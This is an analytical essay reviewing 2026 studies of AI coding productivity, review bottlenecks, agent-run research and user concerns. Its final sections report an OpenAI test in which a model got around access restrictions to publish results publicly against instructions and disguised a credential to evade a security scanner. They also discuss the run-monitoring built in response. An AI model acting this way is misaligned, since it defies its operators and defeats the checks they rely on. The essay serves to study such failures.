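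Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. Overall, AI saves her 25% of her time. If she withholds all the tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the trial will show no saving.

The programmers' forecasts therefore determined which tasks the trial could measure. If those forecasts were accurate, the result understates the time saved. If they were as wrong as in the first trial, holding back tasks may have affected the result less than METR expects.

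METR's data had other problems too. One programmer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR believes AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

### A company that doubled its output

Trials of single tasks can't show how an organisation copes with the extra output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the main version.

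The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company could have contributed to that rise, so the team compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI with that of colleagues in the same months. This gave a smaller increase, to 1.46 times, which is the paper's main estimate.

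The size of the effect is uncertain. Much of the 1.46 comes from a link between accumulated AI use and output, which may exist because productive developers use AI more. The paper's estimates of the average effect of adopting AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers don't appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He et al. accept that this doesn't show what the added code is worth.

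Reviewers could not keep up because the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then. The table shows how the company responded, with approximate shares of all pull requests.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
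| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If the 89% still applied in early 2025, the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold, because the total grew as well.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The team treats this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

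That evidence is limited because developers have to notice a fault before they can undo it. If 2% of changes are faulty and developers notice half of the faults, they will undo 1% of changes. They will also undo 1% if 4% are faulty and they notice only a quarter. The company could tell these cases apart by having people thoroughly check a random sample of unreviewed changes.

The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, because it set no limit on spending for them and had many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44%. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12% and not statistically significant, which fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

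An experiment with consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, first released in 2023, is the best-known evidence that results depend on the task. Its finding, cited by He and colleagues, was that performance dropped on tasks beyond the model's "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary of what it can do. The boundary has moved since 2023, so some of those tasks may now be within a model's ability. The experiment shows that misjudging the boundary can lower performance, but users can't learn from it which side a new task is on.

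### More code but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the estimated output of developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, as a multiple of their output without AI.

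| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a weak-link model, in which people still have to do the later steps and so limit the result. At each stage, the model combines the output of the previous stage, A, with human effort, H. With equal weights, which are a simplification here, the output of one stage is

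Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the most that extra code can add if human effort stays the same.

The 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the pattern in the table. It shows how strong the human bottleneck would have to be to produce that pattern, but it is not separate evidence that the bottleneck exists. The same pattern could arise if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, if developers start more experiments that they never mean to publish, or if they put more changes into each release.

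Users might not want the extra software either. The number of new apps generally rose in four large app marketplaces, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the added apps are worse or people haven't found them yet. Their data also exclude most software that companies write for internal use.

### Is review the bottleneck?

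Pull requests labelled as AI-written at He and colleagues' company took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The delay could come from a shortage of reviewers, or from AI-written changes being more complicated in ways the data don't record.

However, the company also let many changes through without human review. A company that can do this can ship more code than its reviewers can check, but people will know less about that code. Skipping a review can make sense when it would take more effort than the errors it would catch justify, but none of these studies measured how much harm an error does.

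Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The difference disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few prolific people whose work gets little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI closed without explicit review.

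AI-written code may take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found more comments and longer waits, but no difference in the number of rounds. All these comparisons are observational. People choose which work to give to AI, so the differences may come from the work itself.

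Converting code into useful output is just as hard inside an AI company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Counts of merged code can't confirm that the quality is the same. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

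### Two research projects

Open-ended research has no test suite for a reviewer to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

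The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early and presented weak negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

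Twelve of the project's collaborators had made forecasts before seeing any results. One of them skipped some of the questions.

| Forecast | Before the results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least a "weak accept" | Median chance 30% | Both rejected |
| Minor findings that interest the original authors | Median chance 60% | Yes |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
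| A loop of errors the agent can't resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 expected it | None found |

Most of the forecasters expected the papers to fail, often for the right reasons, but they underestimated the engineering. Two papers are too few to show whether a forecast of 30% was well calibrated.

The agents also had AI reviewers. A separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in any round, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. It was milder than the experts and mostly gave a "weak reject". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again.

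Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the model may be better at judging research than at producing it, but note that they can't establish this because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. Testing whether the model can tell good research from bad would require some good papers as well.

The human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have biased their verdicts, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, so the choice of model probably doesn't fully explain the failures. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the study compares the agents with a publication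 standard, not with people under the same limits.

It also shows how much work a reliable verdict can take. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and grading in such depth takes days. Ordinary conference review takes less time but is less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

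### What users worry about

In March 2026, Anthropic published *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, based on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries. Unreliability was the most common concern. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern*, 27% mentioned AI errors, 22% mentioned job losses and the loss of human autonomy, and 16% feared people would think less critically. A summary on the website BestHub appears to include the work of verifying answers in unreliability. One respondent described losing many hours of work to made-up answers.

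The survey can't show how often the models were wrong. People can only complain about errors they have noticed, and the participants in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. The respondents were also users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which conducted the interviews. People who had given up on AI because of its mistakes were probably less likely to take part.

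### When the output is an action

A reviewer can reject a pull request or a research paper before anyone relies on it. But if an agent acts on outside systems while it works, a review of the finished job may come too late.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access, then published its method.

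OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

The method was also good. A reviewer who judged only the result would have approved it, because the fault was in how the model delivered it. Delegating to an agent therefore requires evaluating both the result and the actions that led to it.

OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met such a restriction, so a forecaster who relied on their record would have expected the new model to stop too. OpenAI's tests before deployment did not reveal the problem either.

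Approving each action separately can also fail. On another task, the model disguised a login credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI points out that every step in a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring it, OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who then decides whether the model may continue. It evaluates work in progress, while there is still time to prevent some of the harm.

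A monitor of this kind has to be fast as well as accurate, because an alarm raised after a harmful action helps only to repair the damage. Serious misbehaviour is presumably rare, so most alarms may be false. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 go wrong, and a monitor pauses nine of them along with 5% of the rest. The user sees about 59 pauses, 50 of them false alarms, and may get used to clicking "continue". OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since.

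To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving figures, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. OpenAI had built new tests from observed failures of this kind, so the replays are weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but that covers only what it was able to detect.

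One of the low-severity cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop in its computing environment. The command timed out and did nothing. The low rating reasonably describes what happened, but someone deciding in advance whether to allow the command would have had to consider what it could have done.
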